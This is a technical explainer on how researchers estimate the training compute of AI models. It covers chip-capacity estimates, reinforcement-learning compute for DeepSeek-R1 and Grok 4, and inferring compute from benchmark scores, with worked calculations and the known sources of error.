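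The listed figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is probably too low. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a run of 90 to 165 days, and says it has better evidence for these inputs than for the model's FLOP. At 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak, these inputs imply 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about two to nine times the listed value. Epoch AI has also argued that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but the database gives GPT-5 a higher figure, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone using the listed value for GPT-4.5 should check the current database record first.

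Missing estimates also affect projections. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but that count excludes models whose compute Epoch AI can't estimate.

### Estimating chips per company

Developers reveal more about their total computing capacity than about single training runs. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates how much capacity each of five developers had at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the peak computing power of one H100.

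| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These intervals are much narrower than those for closed models because some of the evidence is official or visible from outside. OpenAI published figures showing that the data centers it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting power to computing capacity requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI had, since newer chips do more computation per watt. The estimates imply about 1,900 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025.

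For the other companies, the evidence is less direct. For Anthropic's capacity, Epoch AI cites a competitor's guess of 1.4 gigawatts from an internal OpenAI memo. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centers. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes serving Gemini to business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. Outside estimates for Meta in mid-2025 split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems.

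All five totals include compute for research, training and serving users, so estimating a single model's training compute from one of them requires knowing how the company divided its compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and development (R&D) and half for serving users, and the R&D share was higher in 2024. R&D compute includes experiments, failed runs and smaller models as well as any one model's final training run.

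The table below shows how much the estimate depends on the final run's share. It assumes a 90-day run, 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak, and that half of OpenAI's capacity goes to R&D. The shares are illustrative.

| Final run's share of R&D compute | Capacity at end of 2024 | Capacity at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
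| 40% | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The highest result is 36 times the lowest, partly because OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled during 2025 and the dates of a training run are often unknown. The calculation would also give the same range for different models, such as GPT-4.1 and o3. A company total is more useful as an upper limit, as it was for GPT-4.

Older models don't provide a reliable estimate of the final run's share of development compute either. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would make the final run 25% to 83% of the total. They drew on GPT-3, two language models from 2022, and Meta's general use of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that by 2024 most of OpenAI's R&D compute was going to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

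A company's total spending on compute can rise while the compute used to train its main model falls. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also believes OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 in 2025 than it had used for GPT-4.5.

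## DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4: reinforcement learning compute

Applying 6ND to a model's pretraining tokens leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has generated itself. This omission used to be negligible because most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning and which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

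### Counting the operations

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model first generates several answers to each question. Each token takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations.

The developer then has to score the answers. For mathematics and programming, ordinary software can compare an answer with the known solution or run tests, which adds almost nothing to the operation count. For tasks such as writing, developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. Scoring takes another two operations per token for each of the reward model's parameters.

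Finally, the model trains on the scored answers at 6N operations per token, though the developer may discard some answers first. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Skipping those answers saves training compute, but not the compute already used to generate them.

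Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters answers a million questions ten times each, at 10,000 tokens per answer. A reward model of the same size scores every answer, and the developer trains on 40% of them.

| Step | Tokens | Operations per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating all answers | 100 billion | 2N | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| Scoring all answers | 100 billion | 2N | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| Training on the answers kept | 40 billion | 6N | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
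| Total | | | 6.4 × 10²¹ |

Applying 6ND to only the kept answers would give 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 40% of the total. Generating and scoring the discarded answers took as much compute as training.

GRPO also compares the model's predictions with those of an earlier copy to keep the model from changing too much at once. This takes another 2N FLOP per token.

### Why utilization is lower

During pretraining, a chip processes all the tokens of a sequence together, so each weight it reads from memory is used for thousands of tokens. When a model generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next, so the chip reads the weights again for every token.

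An H100 can perform about 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and requires two operations per token, so the chip has to work on roughly 300 answers in parallel to run at full speed. Each answer also takes up memory for results from its earlier tokens, which limits how many the chip can handle at once. Sparse models require even more answers in parallel, because each expert receives only a fraction of the tokens.

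In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a separate utilization for reinforcement learning when converting FLOP into GPU-hours. They use 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives 5–20% but the appendix gives 1–10%. The midpoints of these ranges on a log scale are 10% and about 3%, so the choice between them changes a compute estimate by a factor of about three.

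### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The later, peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the GPU-hours for everything DeepSeek did after pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3:

- 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, a first model trained only with reinforcement learning
- 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data
- 41,000 for R1 itself

The figures listed for DeepSeek-R1 total 147,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which matches those figures. However, DeepSeek also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days". Four days is 96 hours, which would raise the total to 155,000 chip-hours.

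At the full BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 147,000 H800-hours would amount to 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table converts the same hours at lower utilizations and compares the results with the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain V3.

| Utilization | Compute after pretraining (FLOP) | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| 5% | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.2 × 10²² | 1.6% |
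| 20% | 1.0 × 10²³ | 3.2% |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10²³ | 6.4% |

The paper also gives enough detail to count operations for R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, using 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or 5.3 million answers in total. The average answer length is less certain. Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps from a chart in the first version of the paper. Answers became much longer after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

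Epoch AI uses eight operations per parameter and token: four for generation, because V3's attention takes about as much arithmetic as its weights at this length, and four for the backward pass. With 4,000 tokens per answer, that gives:

5.3 × 10⁶ × 4,000 × 37 × 10⁹ × 8 = 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

This estimate is low because the formula treats generation as the forward pass of training. Training software normally runs its own forward pass, and GRPO requires another for the earlier copy of the model. Including both raises the number of operations from eight to 12, which gives 2.4 × 10²² FLOP at an average of 10,000 tokens. Over the 101,000 GPU-hours, the two estimates imply a utilization of 2% to 7%. R1-Zero therefore fits the range in Denain and Wu's appendix better than the one in their main text, and reinforcement learning probably added about 1% or less to V3's pretraining compute. In GPU time,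 everything after pretraining added 5.5%.

Chips sit idle when shorter answers finish before the longest ones, which may explain much of the low utilization. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 training steps, so the run needed 650 rounds of generation. DeepSeek served R1 to users at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of the maximum length takes 11 minutes, or 22 minutes after the limit doubled. If every round had to wait for one such answer, generation would have taken 143 of the 198 hours.

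### A hundredfold error in an early estimate

In January 2025, before DeepSeek published these details, Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the same training. The first version of the paper omitted the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI used the figure from an earlier DeepSeek project, 65,536 answers (1,024 questions with 64 answers each). The actual number was 512, which is 128 times smaller. Epoch AI called this assumption the largest source of uncertainty, but the alternative it considered would have changed the estimate by only a factor of two.

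The estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP was too high, given the GPU-hours. At peak BF16 throughput, 101,000 H800-hours amount to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if DeepSeek had run everything in FP8, reaching the estimate would have required 85% utilization.

Epoch AI's cost estimate was much closer than its estimate of operations. It put the training after V3 at about $1 million, while DeepSeek's GPU-hours come to $294,000 at the same price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI had assumed that chip utilization was about the same as in pretraining, but it was far lower. That error offset most of the overcount of operations.

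The mistake hardly affects R1's total training compute. Adding 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP to V3's pretraining would make the total less than 20% too high, well within the factor of three allowed for a "Confident" record. The mistake would matter much more for a model that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### Which stages belong to R1

DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model rather than continuing from R1-Zero. It used R1-Zero's answers to prepare a small set of examples, fine-tuned the base model on them and applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model generated several answers to each of a large set of reasoning questions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. DeepSeek then added 200,000 other examples, returned to the original base model, fine-tuned it on the full set and ran a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

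The total for R1 is 147,000 GPU-hours if it includes the compute used to create the training data. Counting only the training that shaped R1's own weights excludes R1-Zero's 101,000 hours and some of the other 46,000. Epoch AI's rule about base models "used as components" favors the narrower count.

The fine-tuning itself took little compute. The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. The 6ND formula gives 1.9 to 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining compute.

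### Other disclosures

NVIDIA published the GPU-hours for the reasoning phase of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an open model with 253 billion parameters. The Decoder reports about 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly 10²³ FLOP. This conversion implies 20% utilization; at 5%, the compute would be 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10²⁰ FLOP. Both companies relied heavily on training examples generated by other models, and these figures may not include the compute used to generate those examples.

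Epoch AI points out that it is unclear what "reasoning compute" should include, because developers also teach reasoning through ordinary fine-tuning. Two developers could report the same amount while counting different training stages.

According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post, the software company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model. If this is right, applying 6ND to the pretraining tokens would miss more than half of the total. The claim is secondhand and includes no FLOP figure that a database could record.

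### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI did not publish this number. Epoch AI estimated it from what was known about the resources for Grok 3, the previous model, and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that the estimates are quite uncertain because xAI's public statements "are often vague".

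xAI made two relevant claims when it launched Grok 4. It said that it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A chart in its presentation also appeared to show the same amount of pretraining as for Grok 3, and about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. The chart did not make clear whether "compute" meant FLOP or GPU time.

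Converting these claims into FLOP is the weakest step. Calculating the total for Grok 4 from the tenfold increase requires knowing the amount for Grok 3. If reinforcement learning for Grok 3 took 1% as much compute as pretraining, the figure for Grok 4 would be 10%, but if it took 10%, the figure would be 100%.

The table shows what different readings imply if Grok 3 and Grok 4 had the same pretraining. It starts from Epoch AI's figures of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. The middle row assumes that utilization during reinforcement learning was a quarter of that during pretraining, a ratio between those implied by Denain and Wu's two ranges.

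| Reinforcement learning in Grok 4 | Share of pretraining FLOP | Grok 4, if Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3, if Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same FLOP as pretraining | 100% | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Same GPU time as pretraining | 25% | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Amount that fits both listed values | 10% | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI does not appear to have announced a revision of the Grok 3 figure. Its mid-2025 list labels the figure "High-precision", but xAI's description of the model suggests it is too high. xAI said Grok 3 took about ten times the compute of Grok 2, which the same list puts at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would make Grok 3 about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the top row's value. Both figures are above 10²⁶, so Epoch AI's statement that Grok 3 was the first model in its data over that threshold is consistent with either.

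Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At full BF16 speed, those hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ implies 57% utilization. This would be high for pretraining alone, and reinforcement learning should lower the average. If xAI split the hours equally between the two and achieved 40% utilization in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, the total would be only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extensive use of FP8 could explain the gap, since 57% of the BF16 peak is about 29% of the FP8 peak. Otherwise, either the estimate of H100-hours is too low or the FLOP estimate is too high.

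Epoch AI calculated its estimates of Grok 4's electricity use (310 gigawatt-hours) and cost ($490 million) from the 246 million hours, so they can't serve as an independent check on that figure. Anyone using the Grok 4 compute value should allow for an error of at least a factor of two, even if xAI's statements were accurate.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many tasks, including coding. Epoch AI compares only the final training runs, not the experiments that led to them.

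The first part of the argument is that reinforcement learning had become a better use of compute than pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, which uses illustrative figures, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. In a note, Epoch AI puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4.

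OpenAI also could not expand post-training enough to make up the difference. It needed more training tasks, more data, and time for experiments, which take longer on large models. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

The conclusion depends mostly on this second part. In the example, post-training spending would have to grow 91-fold, from $2 million to $182 million, for the new model to cost as much to train as the old one. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers can increase this kind of compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a 91-fold increase takes about eight months, less than the 11 months between September 2024 and the release of GPT-5. GPT-5 could therefore have caught up with GPT-4.5 unless OpenAI ran into the limits Epoch AI describes. Those limits are plausible, but Epoch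 AI infers them from OpenAI's circumstances and has no figures for GPT-5's post-training.

Epoch AI lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in each value, so we can't tell from them which model used more training compute.

### Where the database puts this compute

Epoch AI defines the training compute field in two places in its documentation. In the guide to the fields, the definition is the total, "pretrain + finetune". On the estimation page, the definition covers pretraining and any base models, and Epoch AI adds that fine-tuning compute "is recorded in its associated column". This could mean that fine-tuning compute appears in both columns or only in its own.

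By the same page's definition, training is fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if it is a distinct phase that clearly starts from a pretrained model. R1's reinforcement learning meets the second condition. Including it raises R1's total compute by a few percent at most, but would double the total for a model that used equal amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

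The downloadable data contain further fields. DataHub describes them in its copy from March 2026:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Finetune compute | Compute used for fine-tuning |
| Post-training compute | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, fine-tuning and similar training |
| Base model compute | Training compute of the base model |
| Total compute | Base model plus fine-tuning |
| Distillation or synthetic data compute | Compute used to generate training data with other models |

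The last three columns appear only in the frontier models file. The descriptions of the first two both include fine-tuning, so adding those two columns could count it twice.

Epoch AI's field guide reports a fine-tuning value for 260 of 3,731 models (7%), although 709 models have a base model listed. The guide has no entry for post-training compute, so there is no published count of records with a post-training value. Users can get one by counting the filled cells in the downloaded file, as long as they count models rather than lines of text. DataHub lists the full file at about 21,600 rows, probably because many notes run over several lines.

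The compute that R1-Zero used to generate examples for R1 would naturally go in the separate field for synthetic data. This field doesn't resolve a question Epoch AI raises about GPT-5, which is whether a smaller model's total should also include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

The training time field can cause a further error because, according to Epoch AI's guide, it covers all phases, including reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses the same chips for three months of pretraining at 40% utilization and three months of reinforcement learning at 10%. The average is 25%, so a compiler who applies 40% to all six months overestimates compute by 60%.

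## Leading closed models of 2024: inferring compute from benchmark scores

The compilers could use leaked chip counts to estimate GPT-4's training compute. They had neither chip counts nor token counts for most of the leading closed models that followed, so they estimated compute from benchmark scores instead. Nine of the 25 values in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP are based at least partly on benchmark scores.

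| Model | Release | Listed compute (FLOP) | Other evidence on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | None |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | None |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Compute "similar" to GPT-4's |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | A remark about its cost |
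| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Training cluster, details of Mistral Large |
| GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | None |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | None |

### From a score to a compute value

Epoch AI describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known compute (the reference models) and for the closed models.
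2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, of score against the logarithm of training compute.
3. Read off the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score.
4. Repeat the fit with some of the known data left out, to check that it predicts them reasonably well.
5. Combine the result with any evidence about the developer's computing resources.

For the models on its list, Epoch AI used the median of the results from all available benchmarks.

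Public remarks about training cost can help check a benchmark estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI converts a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The benchmark estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies within that range, but so would an estimate up to three times larger or smaller.

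The curve has the form:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − x₀)))

Here s is the score between 0 and 1, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, x₀ is the value of x at which the score reaches 50%, and b sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives the formula for inferring compute:

x = x₀ + ln(s / (1 − s)) / b

The slope of the curve is b·s·(1 − s), so a small error ds in the score shifts x by ds / (b·s·(1 − s)). The table shows how much an error of one percentage point changes the compute estimate when b = 2.

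| Score | Error in compute |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05× |
| 90% | 1.14× |
| 95% | 1.27× |
| 98% | 1.8× |

The curve flattens near the top, so the same difference in score implies a larger difference in compute there. Moving from 98% to 99% multiplies the inferred compute by 2.2. Epoch AI similarly notes, in describing its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, that a wide range of capabilities can produce nearly the same score near 0% or 100%.

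Some benchmarks become uninformative at scores well below 100%. If 4% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that scores 94% has reached 98% of the highest achievable score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes rescaling scores for the Capabilities Index so that the highest achievable score counts as 1 and random guessing counts as 0. The correction can be large. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had errors in about 40% of its problems.

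### A calculation with one benchmark

Real benchmark scores can rise much more slowly with compute than a curve with b = 2, which at its steepest rises by about 50 points per tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a one-point error in the score changes the inferred compute by 21%. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of 2.6 points for GPT-4o's measured score, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute.

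The table below applies this slope to Epoch AI's GPQA scores, using Llama 3.1-405B as the only reference. That model scored 51% and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation is much cruder than Epoch AI's, but it shows how inaccurate an estimate from a single benchmark can be.

| Model | GPQA score | Compute inferred from GPQA | Epoch AI's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 56% | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
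| GPT-4o | 49% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | 45% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 42% | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ (operation counting) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 33% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (hardware) |

For the five closed models whose listed values come from benchmarks, the single-benchmark results are within a factor of three of the median across benchmarks. The last two rows are more worrying, because Epoch AI estimated those models' compute without using benchmark scores. The calculation overestimates DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of almost seven and underestimates GPT-4's by a factor of about 17. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V2 but scored nine points lower.

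Using more benchmarks reduces errors specific to one test, such as those caused by a developer's focus on science questions, but it also brings in noisier benchmarks. Scores on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute, but Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found much more scatter around the trend than on GPQA.

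### Tests on open models

Epoch AI tested the full procedure by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest.

| Left out | Known compute | Estimate | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B alone | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
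| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

Epoch AI reports an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The root-mean-square error of these seven estimates is 0.36 orders of magnitude, between the 0.29 that "Confident" implies and the 0.61 that "Likely" implies. This is a good result for a method that uses no information about the training run.

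The test result is probably too optimistic for the closed models. Only one model in the test, Llama 3.1-405B, was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the estimates for the closed models are all above that level. Every model in the test also has open weights, so the test can't show whether closed models get more or less performance from the same compute.

### Errors in the reference models

Every benchmark estimate depends on the recorded compute of the reference models. If those records are all too high by the same factor, each curve shifts right on the log scale and every inferred value is too high by that factor. Adding benchmarks doesn't correct the error, and leaving out reference models to test the method doesn't reveal it, because the test compares the estimates with the same inflated records.

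Epoch AI's data contain a likely example of such an inflated record. For Llama 3-70B, Epoch AI averaged an operation count of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a hardware estimate of 9.8 × 10²⁴ to get 7.9 × 10²⁴. The hardware estimate used a utilization of 43%, because Epoch AI reasoned that a smaller model should achieve at least the utilization of Llama 3.1-405B. However, the operation count and the 6.4 million GPU-hours imply a utilization of only 28%. The recorded value is therefore about 25% too high, although Epoch AI used the better figure in its test.

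Other records are less certain than their labels suggest. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the note multiplies a reported 10 trillion tokens by a parameter count of 200 billion from a speculative source, and rates the result "Likely". The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives the same value for an earlier version of GLM-4 but labels it "High-precision". A compiler who chose reference models by that label would use a guess about GLM-4 to estimate the compute of other closed models.

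### Newer models look larger than they are

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better model designs, training methods and data, a trend called algorithmic progress. A closed model newer than the reference models may therefore have needed less compute than they would have to reach the same score, in which case estimating its compute from their curve gives too high a figure.

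The size of this error depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the required compute halves about every eight months (a 2.8-fold fall each year), a guess of about 4× a year from Amodei, and an estimate of about 3× from a study of prices. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. At 3× to 6× a year, a model released one year after the reference models appears to have used three to six times as much training compute as it did.

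Ho and colleagues first combine scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each model. They then assume that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute when algorithms stay the same, and b rises as algorithms improve. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each generation in much the same way. The average k is 0.168, but estimated algorithmic progress varies widely, from 4× a year using k from Llama 2 to 20× using k from Llama 3.1. With a lower k, compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more.

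GPT-4.5 shows how much the assumed rate matters. Ho and colleagues put its capability at 2.09, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o. At k = 0.168, closing that gap with compute alone takes e^(0.32/0.168), or 6.7 times as much. GPT-4.5 came out nine and a half months later, so any progress in that time reduces the amount it needed. Starting from the listed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o gives:

| Assumed progress | Compute for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) |
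|---|---|
| None | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3× a year | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 6× a year | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

The 6× result is close to Epoch AI's listed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI doesn't describe making such a correction, so the match may be a coincidence. The evidence about GPT-4.5's chips and training time implies at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that evidence is right, correcting for progress at 6× a year makes the estimate worse. An average rate of progress can be wrong for a single model because some developers use far more compute than others to reach the same capability at the same time. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well.

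A single yearly factor for algorithmic progress may also be wrong for models of different sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains depend strongly on the scale of training. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress at a factor of 22,000, but at 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be only about a factor of 20. Most of the gain at larger scales came in jumps that a smooth yearly correction misses, from the switch to the Transformer design and from training smaller models on more data for the same compute.

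### Restricting the fit to efficient models

Epoch AI fits the curves only to models that are at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family. To select these models, it first fits a curve to the Llama 3 models alone, then keeps the models that score above that curve for their compute. This removes older models such as GPT-4, which would lower the fitted curves and make the compute estimates for newer closed models too high.

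The filter doesn't guarantee that the reference models match the closed ones in efficiency. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were probably more efficient than Llama 3, so the compute estimates for them could still be too high. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, which was released five months before the first Llama 3 models, could instead be too low. Nobody can check the match directly, because measuring a model's efficiency requires knowing its compute, which is the missing number.

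Selecting models that lie above a curve can introduce another error, because it keeps efficient models but also models whose recorded compute is too low or whose developers optimized them for the benchmarks. The latter shift the fitted curve toward less compute, which makes the estimates for closed models too low. Benchmark optimization matters even without this selection, since Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which supply most of the reference data, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models.

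Ho and colleagues tested for this kind of optimization across models. They estimated that capability was 0.12 higher on benchmarks whose scores leading developers had published than on others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. At k = 0.168, a gap of 0.12 corresponds to a factor of two in compute.

### Distillation and post-training

Distillation can raise a model's scores without a matching increase in its own pretraining. Google described Gemini 1.5 Flash as distilled from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The August 2024 version of Flash scored 50% on GPQA, which corresponds to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the single-benchmark calculation above. Epoch AI points out in its note on the model that this score partly reflects the compute used to train Pro. Amodei said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which removes one reason to doubt that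 model's estimate. The list includes no such statement for the other closed models.

Post-training has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues put the capability of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.97, up from 1.81 for the June version. With the same algorithms, that increase would have taken 2.6 times as much compute. Better post-training of the same pretrained model is a more likely explanation, though Anthropic hasn't published enough to confirm it. Epoch AI lists one value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without saying which version's scores it used.

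*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) models the link between compute and scores more flexibly, with separate terms for release date, developer and individual model. These terms can capture a developer's better data or post-training, which would look like extra compute on a single curve. They don't solve the problem for database compilers, though, because estimating a developer's efficiency requires several of its models with known compute, and the study reports limited data on parameters and training tokens for large proprietary models.

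### The circular link with algorithmic progress

Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress need to know how much compute each model used. If that number was inferred from benchmark scores, it already depends on an assumption about algorithmic progress.

The formula from Ho and colleagues makes the problem easy to see. Suppose a compiler fits reference models with algorithmic quality b₀, then assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. For a model with capability C released t years later, the compiler records:

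ln F = (C − b₀) / k − t ln g

A researcher then uses this record to calculate the model's algorithmic quality:

b = C − k ln F = b₀ + k t ln g

The researcher converts the yearly rise in b, k ln g, back into a reduction in compute and gets exactly g, the rate of progress the compiler assumed. If the compiler assumed no progress (g = 1), the researcher finds none, regardless of how the model was actually trained.

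Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to exclude benchmark-derived values from studies of benchmarks and compute. Its own GPQA data are consistent with this rule, since the compute cells are blank for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other closed models whose compute values, listed elsewhere, come from benchmark scores.

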